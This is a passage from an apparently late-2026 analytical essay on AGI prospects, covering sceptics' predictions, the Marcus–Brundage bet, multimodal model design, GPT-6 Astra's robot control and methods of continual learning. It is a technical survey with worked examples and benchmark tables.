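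Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so they often do better than this. They can also do worse, because an agent that starts with a bad plan may carry out every step correctly and still fail. Something like this happened in a trial that R&D World describes, in which agents had six days and $3,000 to do research. They read the literature, wrote code and ran experiments well enough, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, made poor use of reviewers' feedback, and submitted papers that earned "reject" and "strong reject" scores.

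### Could AGI be infeasible?

Some critics argue that nobody will build AGI, at least with any computer now in prospect. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argues this from physics and cost in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Computers have to move data between memory and processors, which takes time and energy, and he thinks chip designers have used up most of the easy improvements. Since steady gains in AI require exponentially growing resources, he expects costs to end scaling fairly soon. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, for which good training data is expensive to collect.

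Both sides accept the exponential cost, because Amodei's own formula implies it. Dettmers also has to assume that nothing else will make up for slower progress in chips. Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that current AI leaves much of the capacity of existing chips idle. Better algorithms also help. If they keep cutting the computation needed to a third of the previous year's level, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a tenfold gain would take about two years even if chips and budgets stopped growing, compared with about one year now. Dettmers's limits would therefore roughly halve the pace, unless finding better algorithms itself requires ever more computation, which it might.

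Iris van Rooij and colleagues go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), claiming a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person might do in it. She must find a program, below some fixed length, that is noticeably better than chance at doing what a person might do. They prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture about hard computing problems is false, no method can in general find such a program in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

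The weak point is "in general", because the proof has to cover every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns devised to be impossible to learn, and human behaviour may be much more orderly than that. Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed and leaves out the built-in tendencies of particular learning systems. Language models are some evidence that human behaviour is more orderly, since they predict what people write far better than chance, while the theorem's bar is only slightly above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem concerns how the computation required grows as situations get harder, so success on easy ones proves little. That is fair, but then the theorem doesn't establish whether the computation becomes prohibitive before or after AGI.

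Bakshi makes the milder argument that no single advance in architecture can produce AGI. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none of these fields can be reduced to another. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean each requirement needs its own invention. One flood can change a whole economy, even though economics doesn't reduce to hydrology.

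### What critics predicted

LeCun made a famous sceptical prediction in a podcast in January 2022. He believed that no text explained that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, and that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. According to The Financial News (2025), LeCun said in October 2025 that language models would be obsolete within five years, a prediction that is still open.

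| Date | Claim | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table (LeCun) | Overtaken |
| May 2024 | Language models have a very limited grasp of logic (LeCun) | Overtaken: Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath |
| May 2024 | They can't plan hierarchically (LeCun) | Largely overtaken in software, where agents direct hundreds of subagents; weaker in open-ended research |
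| May 2024 | They have no persistent memory (LeCun) | Stands for the weights; notes are a partial substitute |
| May 2024 | They don't understand the physical world (LeCun) | Simple questions no longer show it, but there are still no general household robots |
| 2025 | No single system will solve more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 (Marcus) | Held, by Marcus's own count |
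| October 2025 | Language models will be obsolete within five years (LeCun) | Open, though the strongest public models are still language models |
| September 2026 | Astra will do best where answers can be checked and struggle with open-ended work (Marcus) | Fits its score of about 21% on freelance projects |

The claims that failed were mostly about what a model could learn from text or how well it could reason. The remaining claims concern lasting memory, the physical world, and reliability in work without a clear right answer. They still stand partly because several are hard to refute. Anyone could check the claim about the table by typing in a question, but no agreed experiment would show that a model has "deep understanding". The claims about memory and household robots can be tested more clearly. A robot that could tidy any kitchen would plainly meet LeCun's objection, and an assistant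 that still knew the firm's rules after a year, without a notes file, would resolve much of Hassabis's concern.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus deserves credit for agreeing to a test in advance. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he and Miles Brundage published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

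A panel of judges will decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, up to roughly $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work per task.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes, motives and plot twists | Unclear; some models accept video, which is only the start |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably within reach; a whole novel fits in the context window |
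| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations | Open; Astra guessed about half the time when it didn't know an answer |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Met for small puzzle games, not shown for games in general |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible, since a harness can look up every case |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Open; agents write code on this scale, but "bug-free" is strict |
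| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Open |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Open |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Arguably met by the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably within reach; Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof |

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of these tasks. That was defensible under the exact terms of the bet, which require 20 out of 20 papers on the last task, but it understates how close AI has come on some of the others. The Navier–Stokes proof came within days of his post, though judges could disagree about whether it counts because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. On video games, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave only about an 80% chance that by the end of this year an AI with a generic harness would play Pokémon, or something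 similarly hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old. The bet asks for "almost any" game, which is a much harder test.

Brundage can lose two tasks and still win the bet. If those are the books and the screenplays, he has to win all the others, including the obituaries, the legal briefs and the bug-free code. AI can already sometimes produce a decent version of each of these three. The bet requires it to do so without invented facts, invented cases or bugs, so the result may depend on reliability, which Marcus has been asking about since the 1990s.

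## Can one model take in any kind of input, and does it help?

Yann LeCun thinks AI needs much richer data than text, and any-format input is appealing because a single network could take in all of it. A transformer works on lists of numbers, one list per token, so it can process anything engineers can turn into such lists. Keeping the number of lists manageable is harder, and it isn't obvious that receiving more kinds of input makes a model more capable in general.

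### From pixels to tokens

Take a colour image that is 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. The usual method is to cut it into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

224 ÷ 16 = 14 patches in each direction, and 14 × 14 = 196 patches in all

Each pixel has three numbers (red, green and blue), so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One matrix multiplication, with weights learned in training, turns this into a list of the length the transformer uses for words. The software also adds the patch's position, because otherwise the network couldn't distinguish the top of the image from the bottom. After that, the transformer handles the 196 patches much as it would handle 196 words.

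A lease would be unreadable in an image this small. The capital letters on an A4 page shrunk to 224 pixels would be about two pixels high. At 896 by 896 pixels they would be legible, but the page would take up 3,136 tokens.

Video multiplies the count by the number of frames. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, sampled their training videos at one frame per second. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so its cost grows roughly with the square of their number:

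| Input | Tokens | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 196 | 38,416 |
| A minute of video at 1 frame per second | 11,760 | 138 million |
| A minute of video at 30 frames per second | 352,800 | 124 billion |

(If tokens attend only to earlier ones, the number of pairs is about half this, but the ratios are the same.) Sixty frames therefore take 3,600 times as much attention computation as one. Video at 30 frames per second would fill a million-token context window in under three minutes. Dropping frames solves this but loses information. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so a model that gets one frame per second may get one frame of the cup on the table and the next of the pieces, with none of the fall.

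Sound needs more preparation, because a single sample of a recording means almost nothing on its own. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, first measures how strong each pitch is in short, overlapping slices of the recording, then converts the measurements into 50 tokens per second. A minute of sound becomes 3,000 tokens, compared with 2.6 million samples per channel on a CD. This works because engineers already knew that pitch matters in speech.

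Producing an image is a different problem from taking one in, since no model can list a probability for every possible picture. Tong and colleagues used a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a clean image z₀ with random noise ε:

z(t) = (1 − t) × ε + t × z₀, with t between 0 and 1

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and takes 25 small steps in the predicted direction. The same transformer predicts the next token when the data is text, so one network can produce both images and text.

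### Four designs

The easiest way to add a modality is to join a separate encoder to a language model. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang et al., 2025) describes a typical arrangement, with separate encoders for images, video and speech. Each encoder has an adapter that converts its output into lists of numbers the language model can use. A developer can build this from networks that already work, but every new format needs another encoder. Encoders can also lose information. One trained to match photographs with captions may discard a faint stain on a wall, so the language model never receives that detail.

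The alternative is to train one network on all the modalities from the start. Two studies of this approach tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared models with and without a separate image encoder, all trained on images and text together from scratch, and found that they performed about equally well. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, varied when images were added to the training and found that adding them early was better.

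In its largest comparison, Meta trained two models on two trillion tokens with the same total amount of visual data. One received images throughout, and the other received only text for the first 60% of training. The second model scored slightly lower on both language tests (51.8% against 52.9%) and visual ones (40.7% against 41.4%). Smaller experiments suggested a reason, called "vision laziness" in the study. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less attention it later paid to the image and the more it relied on what the words made likely.

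The gap is modest, but it is a bad sign for any-format input, because a model would first encounter an unplanned format after all training has finished, which is as late as possible.

A model that reads bytes would accept any file without anyone having to plan for its format, because every computer file is a string of bytes and there are only 256 possible bytes. But the inputs would be much longer. Our small image contains 150,528 bytes uncompressed, 768 times its number of patches, and attention over the bytes takes almost 590,000 times as much computation. Compressed files are shorter, but the meaning of each byte then depends on many earlier ones, so the model would more or less have to learn to decompress the file.

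Perceiver IO, which DeepMind published in 2021, reduces the computation needed for long inputs. It uses attention to gather information from the whole input into a fixed number of internal slots, for example 512, and the deeper layers then work only on the slots. For an image of 50,176 pixels, with one token per pixel, ordinary attention would compare about 2.5 billion pairs in every layer. With 512 slots, Perceiver IO needs about 26 million comparisons to read the image and 262,000 in each later layer. To produce its output, the network makes one query per output item, and each query retrieves information from the slots. DeepMind used this design for text as raw bytes, images, video with sound, and the game StarCraft II.

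Perceiver IO has to fit all its input through a fixed set of slots, so it could lose one decisive clause in a long contract. Designers also still have to supply the positions and the output queries. A smaller version of the idea has become common in the image adapters that Yuan and colleagues describe, which also use a fixed set of learned slots.

| Design | What a new format requires | Main drawback |
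|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | A new encoder and adapter | Information lost before the language model gets it |
| Joint training | A way to cut the data into tokens, and retraining | Formats must be known in advance |
| Bytes | Nothing, in principle | Very long inputs |
| Perceiver IO | Positions and output queries | A narrow passage for detail |

DeepMind's 2022 model Gato turned text, image patches, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints into one stream of tokens. Its single transformer, with 1.2 billion weights, learned 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of them, it achieved more than half of an expert's score. All of these formats were in its training data, so Gato is evidence that one network can learn many formats, but very little evidence about whether it could handle a new one.

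### Parsing a file without perceiving it

Suppose the letting firm buys a damp meter that saves its readings in an undocumented format. An agent that writes code can open the file, notice that the data comes in repeating groups of twelve bytes, guess that the first four bytes of each group record the time, and write a program that plots the rest. It can then report that the north wall of flat 14 is getting wetter. The agent has converted the readings into a chart or a table, formats it already handles, without perceiving damp itself.

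This is enough for a lot of work. People do the same, since nobody perceives X-rays or seismic waves directly, and a radiologist looks at a picture. Humans wouldn't meet a standard for general intelligence that required native perception of every kind of data.

Conversion has a limit, however, because whoever writes the program decides what to keep. A transcript of a boiler-room recording would be blank, even if an experienced plumber could hear a failing pump in the recording. The agent could plot the pitches and look for a pattern, but it would first have to suspect that the pitches mattered, which a model trained on recordings of thousands of boilers would not need to do.

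Converting an input to text can also work better than giving the model the original. GPT-5 and other models of its time solved more visual puzzles from a written description than from the picture.

Leading models still handle fairly few formats directly. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts only text, images, sound and video, and both it and Mythos 5 return only text. OpenAI's main models produce more kinds of output. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Greg Brockman says that image generation in ChatGPT is based on the same GPT architecture as text, and he puts speech in the same family.

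Gemini's list does not include touch, smell or the raw output of scientific instruments, but researchers can still give a model such data by converting it. For example, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) examines how well GPT-6 Astra understands touch, though presumably someone first has to turn the sensor's readings into pictures or numbers.

### What one modality does for another

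A model that can take in more formats can do more jobs. It is less certain whether learning from images or video also makes a model better at everything else. Researchers can test this by training several small models that differ only in their data.

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same text plus about as much data of other kinds. They measured language performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better. Adding video had little effect on perplexity, which was slightly better than with text alone on web text and slightly worse on a separate collection of notes. Captioned images raised perplexity more than video did, and Tong and colleagues attribute this to the unusual language of captions.

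Training on text helps a model's vision much more than training on visual data helps its language. When the Meta study kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and increased text from zero to 200 billion, every measure of visual understanding improved. Some of the gain may come from the model reading the test questions better, since they are asked in words. But the model also got better at modelling images without any text prompt, so better reading can't explain all of it.

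The strangest result concerns very simple pictures. Meta trained models half on text and half on images of one kind, then compared their perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone:

| Images added to the text | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds in a single colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video frames | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

These changes are small (comparable models in the study had perplexities of about 15 to 19), but it is surprising that blank rectangles improved the model's language while photographs made it worse. A model can't learn about the physical world from a red rectangle, so the benefit must have some other cause, perhaps the effect of a very easy second task on training. When a developer reports that adding images improved a model's text scores, the gain may therefore have nothing to do with what is in the images.

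The effect also depended on which weights the modalities shared. When they shared all of them, perplexity got worse by 0.272, even with the plain backgrounds. The improvement of 0.211 appeared only when text and images shared attention but had separate feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token by itself. A model that handles every format therefore seems to work best if some of its weights are specific to each format. Engineers may not have to build those separate parts themselves. When Tong and colleagues trained a mixture of experts, some experts came to specialise in text and others in images without anyone assigning them.

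The evidence of transfer is better when the target is a visual task. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They trained others on only 20 billion tokens of such questions, plus 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text, and all of these did better. Varied data evidently helped more than additional image questions, but plain text also worked, which suggests that the variety mattered more than the extra senses.

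Meta also tested transfer one concept at a time, using computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. For example, the researchers removed every yellow object from the data on drawing scenes but kept yellow in the data on answering questions about them. The model learned to recognise yellow but could not draw it. The same happened with shapes. Size, number and spatial relations did carry over from answering to drawing, but hardly at all from drawing to answering. But a model that had been trained to draw a colour later learned to recognise it faster than one with no earlier training on that colour.

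In a person, being able to recognise yellow but not pick the yellow crayon would be a worrying symptom. At this scale, at least, the network shares knowledge between tasks much less freely than the idea of one general mind would suggest.

Vision may also need an enormous amount of data. Tong and colleagues estimated how much training data is best for a model of a given size. In ordinary dense models, the ratio of visual to text data grows with the number of weights N as

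ratio ∝ N^0.57

so a model with a trillion weights would need a ratio about 51 times higher than a model with a billion. With a mixture of experts, their fitted exponents imply a rise of only about ten times. They based these curves on training runs of up to about 10²¹ operations, tiny beside those behind leading models, so the large numbers are extrapolations.

### Visual reasoning in 2026

The 2025 comparisons with people, in which GPT-5 fell well short on spatial tasks, are now out of date. Astra is clearly better at seeing than its predecessors. OpenAI reports these results:

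| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding items on the screens of professional software (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 92.7% | 76.9% |
| Computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | 95.9% | 83.3% |
| Transcribing printed string quartets (1.0 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The music result is the most striking, because a printed score is packed with small marks whose meaning depends on their exact position. These figures have no human baseline, and they cover drawings, screens and pages, which are flat and static.

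One robotics comparison does include people. RoboMME has 16 tasks in which a robot must remember something it was shown earlier, such as where an object went or how many times to repeat a movement. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1%, compared with a human reference of 90.5%. Astra matched or exceeded the human reference on 13 of the 16 tasks. Because the people used a different interface, this is weak evidence that Astra is better than a person at these tasks, but it is fairly good evidence that Astra can follow and remember what happens in a scene.

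### A language model that moves a robot

Of all modalities, language models were expected to be worst at movement. Google's SayCan (2022) used a language model only to break a job into steps, such as finding a rag and going to the spill, and left the movements to other software. A year later, Google further trained a vision model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into the position and rotation of a gripper. This model, RT-2, was the first "vision-language-action" model. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second and ran on four AI chips outside the robot.

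Astra doesn't use this extra stage. The harness sends it camera images, Astra writes the coordinates where the gripper should go next, and ordinary software moves the arm. This is partly a case of conversion, because Astra treats movement as text. An OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the picture improved with each attempt as Astra reviewed the previous one.

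Several groups have since tested Astra more systematically. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ran 2,100 trials on the RoboDojo benchmark, where Astra beat all 40 publicly listed systems. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on simulated sorting and stacking, and *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) covered six areas, from navigation to finger control. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a trade publication's article on 虎嗅网, reports on simpler tests of picking and placing.

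| Task | Astra's success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tasks (RoboMME) | 92.1% | 60.8% for the best system on the leaderboard |
| Navigating by spoken-style instructions (RxR) | 92% | Ahead of the other systems in the same tests |
| Sorting, stacking and turning objects (RoboLab) | 57.1% | 42.9% for the best specialised model |
| General manipulation (RoboDojo) | 22.5% | 0.9% for GPT-5.5 with the same interface |
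| Putting a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece | 2 of 20 | |

Astra's success rate falls as a task depends more on precise contact. It nearly always identifies what to pick up and where to take it, but often fails at the last few millimetres. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports the same pattern in tests at a robotics company founded by Xu Huazhe, where Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but couldn't stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu thinks the model can identify and locate objects but doesn't really understand how they respond to force.

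Speed is an even bigger obstacle for now. 虎嗅网 reports that a single decision takes 18.56 seconds, and that putting a pen in a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. A robot on a BMW production line has 37 seconds to load a part, enough for one or two such decisions. In one set of 50 RoboDojo attempts, direct control used 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million per attempt. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot that depended on it would stop whenever the connection dropped. "Currently it's not very useful," Haoxiang You, a doctoral student in robotics at Yale, told Williams.

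One remedy is to have a small specialised model propose movements and Astra only approve or reject them, which raises success in one test from 5.8% to 25.8%, according to 虎嗅网. This looks like a return to the old arrangement of planner and executor, except that the planner can take over the arm when necessary.

The hope behind any-format input was largely that new modalities would produce general ability. Astra is slow, but it beat specialised robot models on several benchmarks, even though they had far more practice at producing movement. The jump from 0.9% to 22.5% came with a model that had also improved sharply at computer use and three-dimensional design, and the simplest explanation is that general ability made a new modality possible, rather than the other way round. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much video or robot data Astra trained on, so robot data may also have contributed.

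### Learning to predict from video

LeCun would reply that robots need a world model trained on video, and such models have made progress too. The best known from his former laboratory is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025). Meta hid parts of each clip in over a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. It then trained a second network, on only 62 hours of robot recordings, to predict how the description changes when a robot arm moves.

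V-JEPA 2 plans its actions in the way LeCun recommends, with a picture as its goal, and carries out only the first step of each plan. In two laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, which is impressive for so little robot data. But it took about 16 seconds to choose each action, which is nearly as slow as Astra, and the tasks were simpler than most of those in the table above.

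Google DeepMind's Genie models generate the pictures as well. The first Genie (2024) learned from videos of platform games with no record of which buttons the player had pressed, so it inferred a small set of actions that explained the change from each frame to the next. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in at 24 frames per second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, which is long enough to train an agent on short tasks but not on tasks that take a working day.

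Tong, LeCun and colleagues tested whether a world model needs its own architecture. They trained their ordinary multimodal transformer to predict a robot's next camera view from four frames and a movement written as text. To plan a route, the software sampled 120 sequences of movements and kept the ones whose predicted final views looked most like the goal. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation and 50 billion of general video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. In a second experiment, performance was close to its best when navigation made up only 1% of the training data.

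This supports LeCun's claim that watching video teaches a model how the world behaves. It gives less support to the claim that language models are a dead end, because the network is a transformer that also predicts the next word, and adding plain text to the navigation data helped too, though less than adding video.

Prediction seems to help specialised robot models. The strongest one in the RoboLab comparison, FLUX 3 Action, scored 42.9%. It is a "world action model", which learns to predict how a scene will develop as well as what to do. The best vision-language-action model scored 28.0%. The two differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to prediction.

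### OpenAI drops video generation

OpenAI had to choose between these approaches in 2026. When it launched its second video generator, the company argued in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that systems that can simulate the world would be critical for AI that deeply understands it. Seven months later, on April 26, 2026, it shut the product down.

Brockman's explanation was mostly about computing power. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and said that OpenAI couldn't pursue both. OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture. The interviewer noted that Demis Hassabis had named an image generator as the thing that felt closest to AGI, and asked whether OpenAI might be missing something. Brockman answered "absolutely". He also said that research on Sora would continue for robotics.

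*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that at the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers still assumed that robots would need models like Sora. They then found that Astra could control robots directly, and by November the company had moved its robotics researchers into the teams that work on general models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes this to mean that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

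The small experiments give some support to OpenAI's position. In Meta's study, training a model to generate images did almost nothing for its language or its understanding of images, and the best mixture devoted only 5% of training to generation. A large video generator therefore looks like an expensive way to build a model that understands. But the study used still images and small models, and it leaves open whether a much larger model might learn to use generation as an internal simulator. It also gives no reason to ignore video as data. Tong and colleagues found that training on video helped with planning, and OpenAI can do that without selling a video generator.

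The choice was not purely scientific either. Shao reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and pressure to cut side projects. Google and xAI continued working on video, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that OpenAI may not have finished with it either. On the evidence so far, the choice was a sensible use of limited computing power. It is most likely to prove wrong in cases like the puzzle pieces and unfolded clothes.

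### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether extra modalities make a system more general, researchers could train several models on identical text and then give each the same amount of further training on different data: more text, real video with sound, or the same video with its frames and patches shuffled. The shuffled video is a necessary control because the blank rectangles improved language performance without containing any information about the world.

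All the models would then get a fixed number of examples to learn tasks that none of them had trained on, including text problems of an unfamiliar kind and readings from a touch sensor. If the model trained on real video needed clearly fewer examples than the others, and its lead grew as the models got larger, the result would confirm the position of LeCun's side. If shuffled video or more text did just as well, extra modalities would be useful only for particular jobs.

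Any-format input itself needs a simpler test. Researchers would give a finished model undocumented output from thirty obscure instruments, let it write any code, and compare its answers with those of networks built for each instrument. A model that came close on most of them would have any-format input for practical purposes, whether it took in the data directly or parsed it with code. The model would need no new training for this test.

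## Can a model keep learning after training?

The employee who corrected the letting firm's assistant wants it to retain the correction. The most direct way would be to train it into the model's weights, but developers rarely do this with a model in use, because training on new material can damage what the model has already learned. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning means learning something lasting without causing it.

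*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that presents a new benchmark, describes the options with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness keeps outside them, and e for new experience. U is the procedure that updates θ and s. A system can learn by changing θ, s or both. Today's products almost never change θ, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues give them zero for long-term memory storage.

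### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

Take a model with only two weights that predicts how many keys a tenant should get:

keys = w₁ × flat + w₂ × parking

"Flat" and "parking" each equal 1 if the tenant has it and 0 if not. Both weights start at 1, so the model correctly predicts one key for a flat and two for a flat with parking. Then the firm fits keypads to the flats. Tenants without parking now need no key, while tenants with parking still get two, one for the gate and one for the garage.

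Suppose the firm trains the model only on the case that changed, a flat without parking. The squared error is w₁², which has a slope of 2w₁ with respect to w₁ and zero with respect to w₂. With a step size of 0.25, each round of training halves w₁:

| Round | w₁ | w₂ | Flat only (should be 0) | Flat with parking (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
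| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

The model has learned the new rule, but it now leaves tenants with parking one key short, though none of the new data was about them. This happened because the old skill also used w₁. The model has room for both skills, since w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would give the right answer in both cases. If the firm had mixed some old examples into the training, the model would have reached those weights.

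Training a network on new data can make it lose old skills, a problem researchers first described in small networks in 1989. People forget too, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that they do so gradually and often usefully, while a network's loss can be sudden and complete. Mixing old examples into the new data, known as replay, helps in large models as well as small ones. But a language model's old skills come from trillions of tokens of training data, which a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't have.

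### Keeping experience outside the weights

The simplest outside memory is the context window. The harness keeps the whole record of past work in it, and the model draws on whatever is relevant. Nothing gets lost until the window is full, but an office that handles 100 messages a day at 500 tokens each would fill a million-token window in 20 working days.

Retrieval allows a much larger store. After a job, the model writes a short note, and the harness files it with search terms. When a new job arrives, the harness or the model searches the store and copies the best matches into the context. Mem0, one such system, fetched the ten most relevant memories at each step in a recent test. The weak point is the search, which can miss a useful note if the request is worded differently. For example, a tenant may write that the lights keep going off, while the useful note is about the fuse box in flat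 12.

Compaction instead replaces the record with a summary whenever the window is nearly full. The losses compound over a long job. If each round kept 90% of the details, ten rounds would keep about 35%. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the agent was supposed to follow.

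*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) sorts the ways in which such memories go bad over a long deployment:

- Compression: the system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the later questions will be.
- Interference: similar entries get in each other's way, such as two tenants called Khan.
- Revision: a fact changes, and the agent answers with last year's rent.
- Maintenance: someone replaces the model or moves the store, and knowledge disappears.

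These are mostly familiar from office filing, and good filing habits should reduce them.

Tablan and colleagues tested how much agents can learn from an outside memory. They gave agents 97 banking tasks with a simulated customer and about 700 policy documents to search. Each agent attempted every task four times. After an attempt, the agent wrote down one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search these rules on later attempts. In one version of the test, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

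With Mistral Large, a freely downloadable model, the verdict alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent with no memory, and the corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, but their comparison agent could already search all the policies, so the control is reasonable.

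However, the agents were repeating the same tasks, so the test mostly measures whether they could reuse an answer, and they often couldn't. Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks without memory, and it solved only 22 of those even once after being shown the correct steps.

### Writing experience into the weights

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single task. It did well on the earlier ARC benchmarks, in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The software makes extra practice puzzles by rotating the pairs or swapping their colours. It hides one answer at a time, briefly trains the model to produce it, and then gives the model the actual puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the technique reached 53.5% on the first benchmark in 2024. In 2025, the winning entry on the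 harder second benchmark scored 24% using the technique and synthetic data.

Usually the software then discards the changed weights, so learning doesn't accumulate. A related method keeps training the model as it reads a long document, storing what it reads in the weights rather than in the context window. Tandon and colleagues reported in 2025 that this was 2.7 times as fast as ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than ordinary attention at finding one exact detail, which is a serious fault in an assistant that has to read documents such as leases.

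SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, is meant to make lasting changes. The model writes its own training data:

1. It reads a passage and writes out what follows from it, as a student might make revision notes.
2. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on these notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If it does well, the software trains the original model to write more notes of that kind.

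The fourth step distinguishes SEAL from ordinary fine-tuning because it makes the model better at preparing material to learn from. A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of questions correctly before training on the passages and 33.5% after training on them alone. Adding notes it wrote before any practice raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. But testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, the method needs questions with known answers, and scores on earlier passages still fell as the model learned new ones.

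O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the forgetting in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. After training the model on the last fact, they asked it about the other nineteen. Some questions required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine flask could hold liquid nitrogen.

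| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation, with answers written by the teacher | 13% |
| Distillation, with answers written by the student | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

In distillation, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the fact. Distillation worked better when the student trained on its own answers, but plain training on varied examples worked better than either version.

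O'Neill and colleagues also found that whether the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later ones. When they taught it one fact and then ten others, it answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly if the other ten came with varied examples, and 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Some of the forgetting was a loss of access to facts the model still partly retained. Even when it failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the statement itself.

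Even so, after learning only twenty facts by the best method, the model correctly answered fewer than half the questions about earlier ones. A letting firm produces twenty new facts in a morning. Putting the fact in the prompt gave 91% correct answers, though under more lenient marking. A larger model might forget less, but notes are clearly better for plain facts at present.

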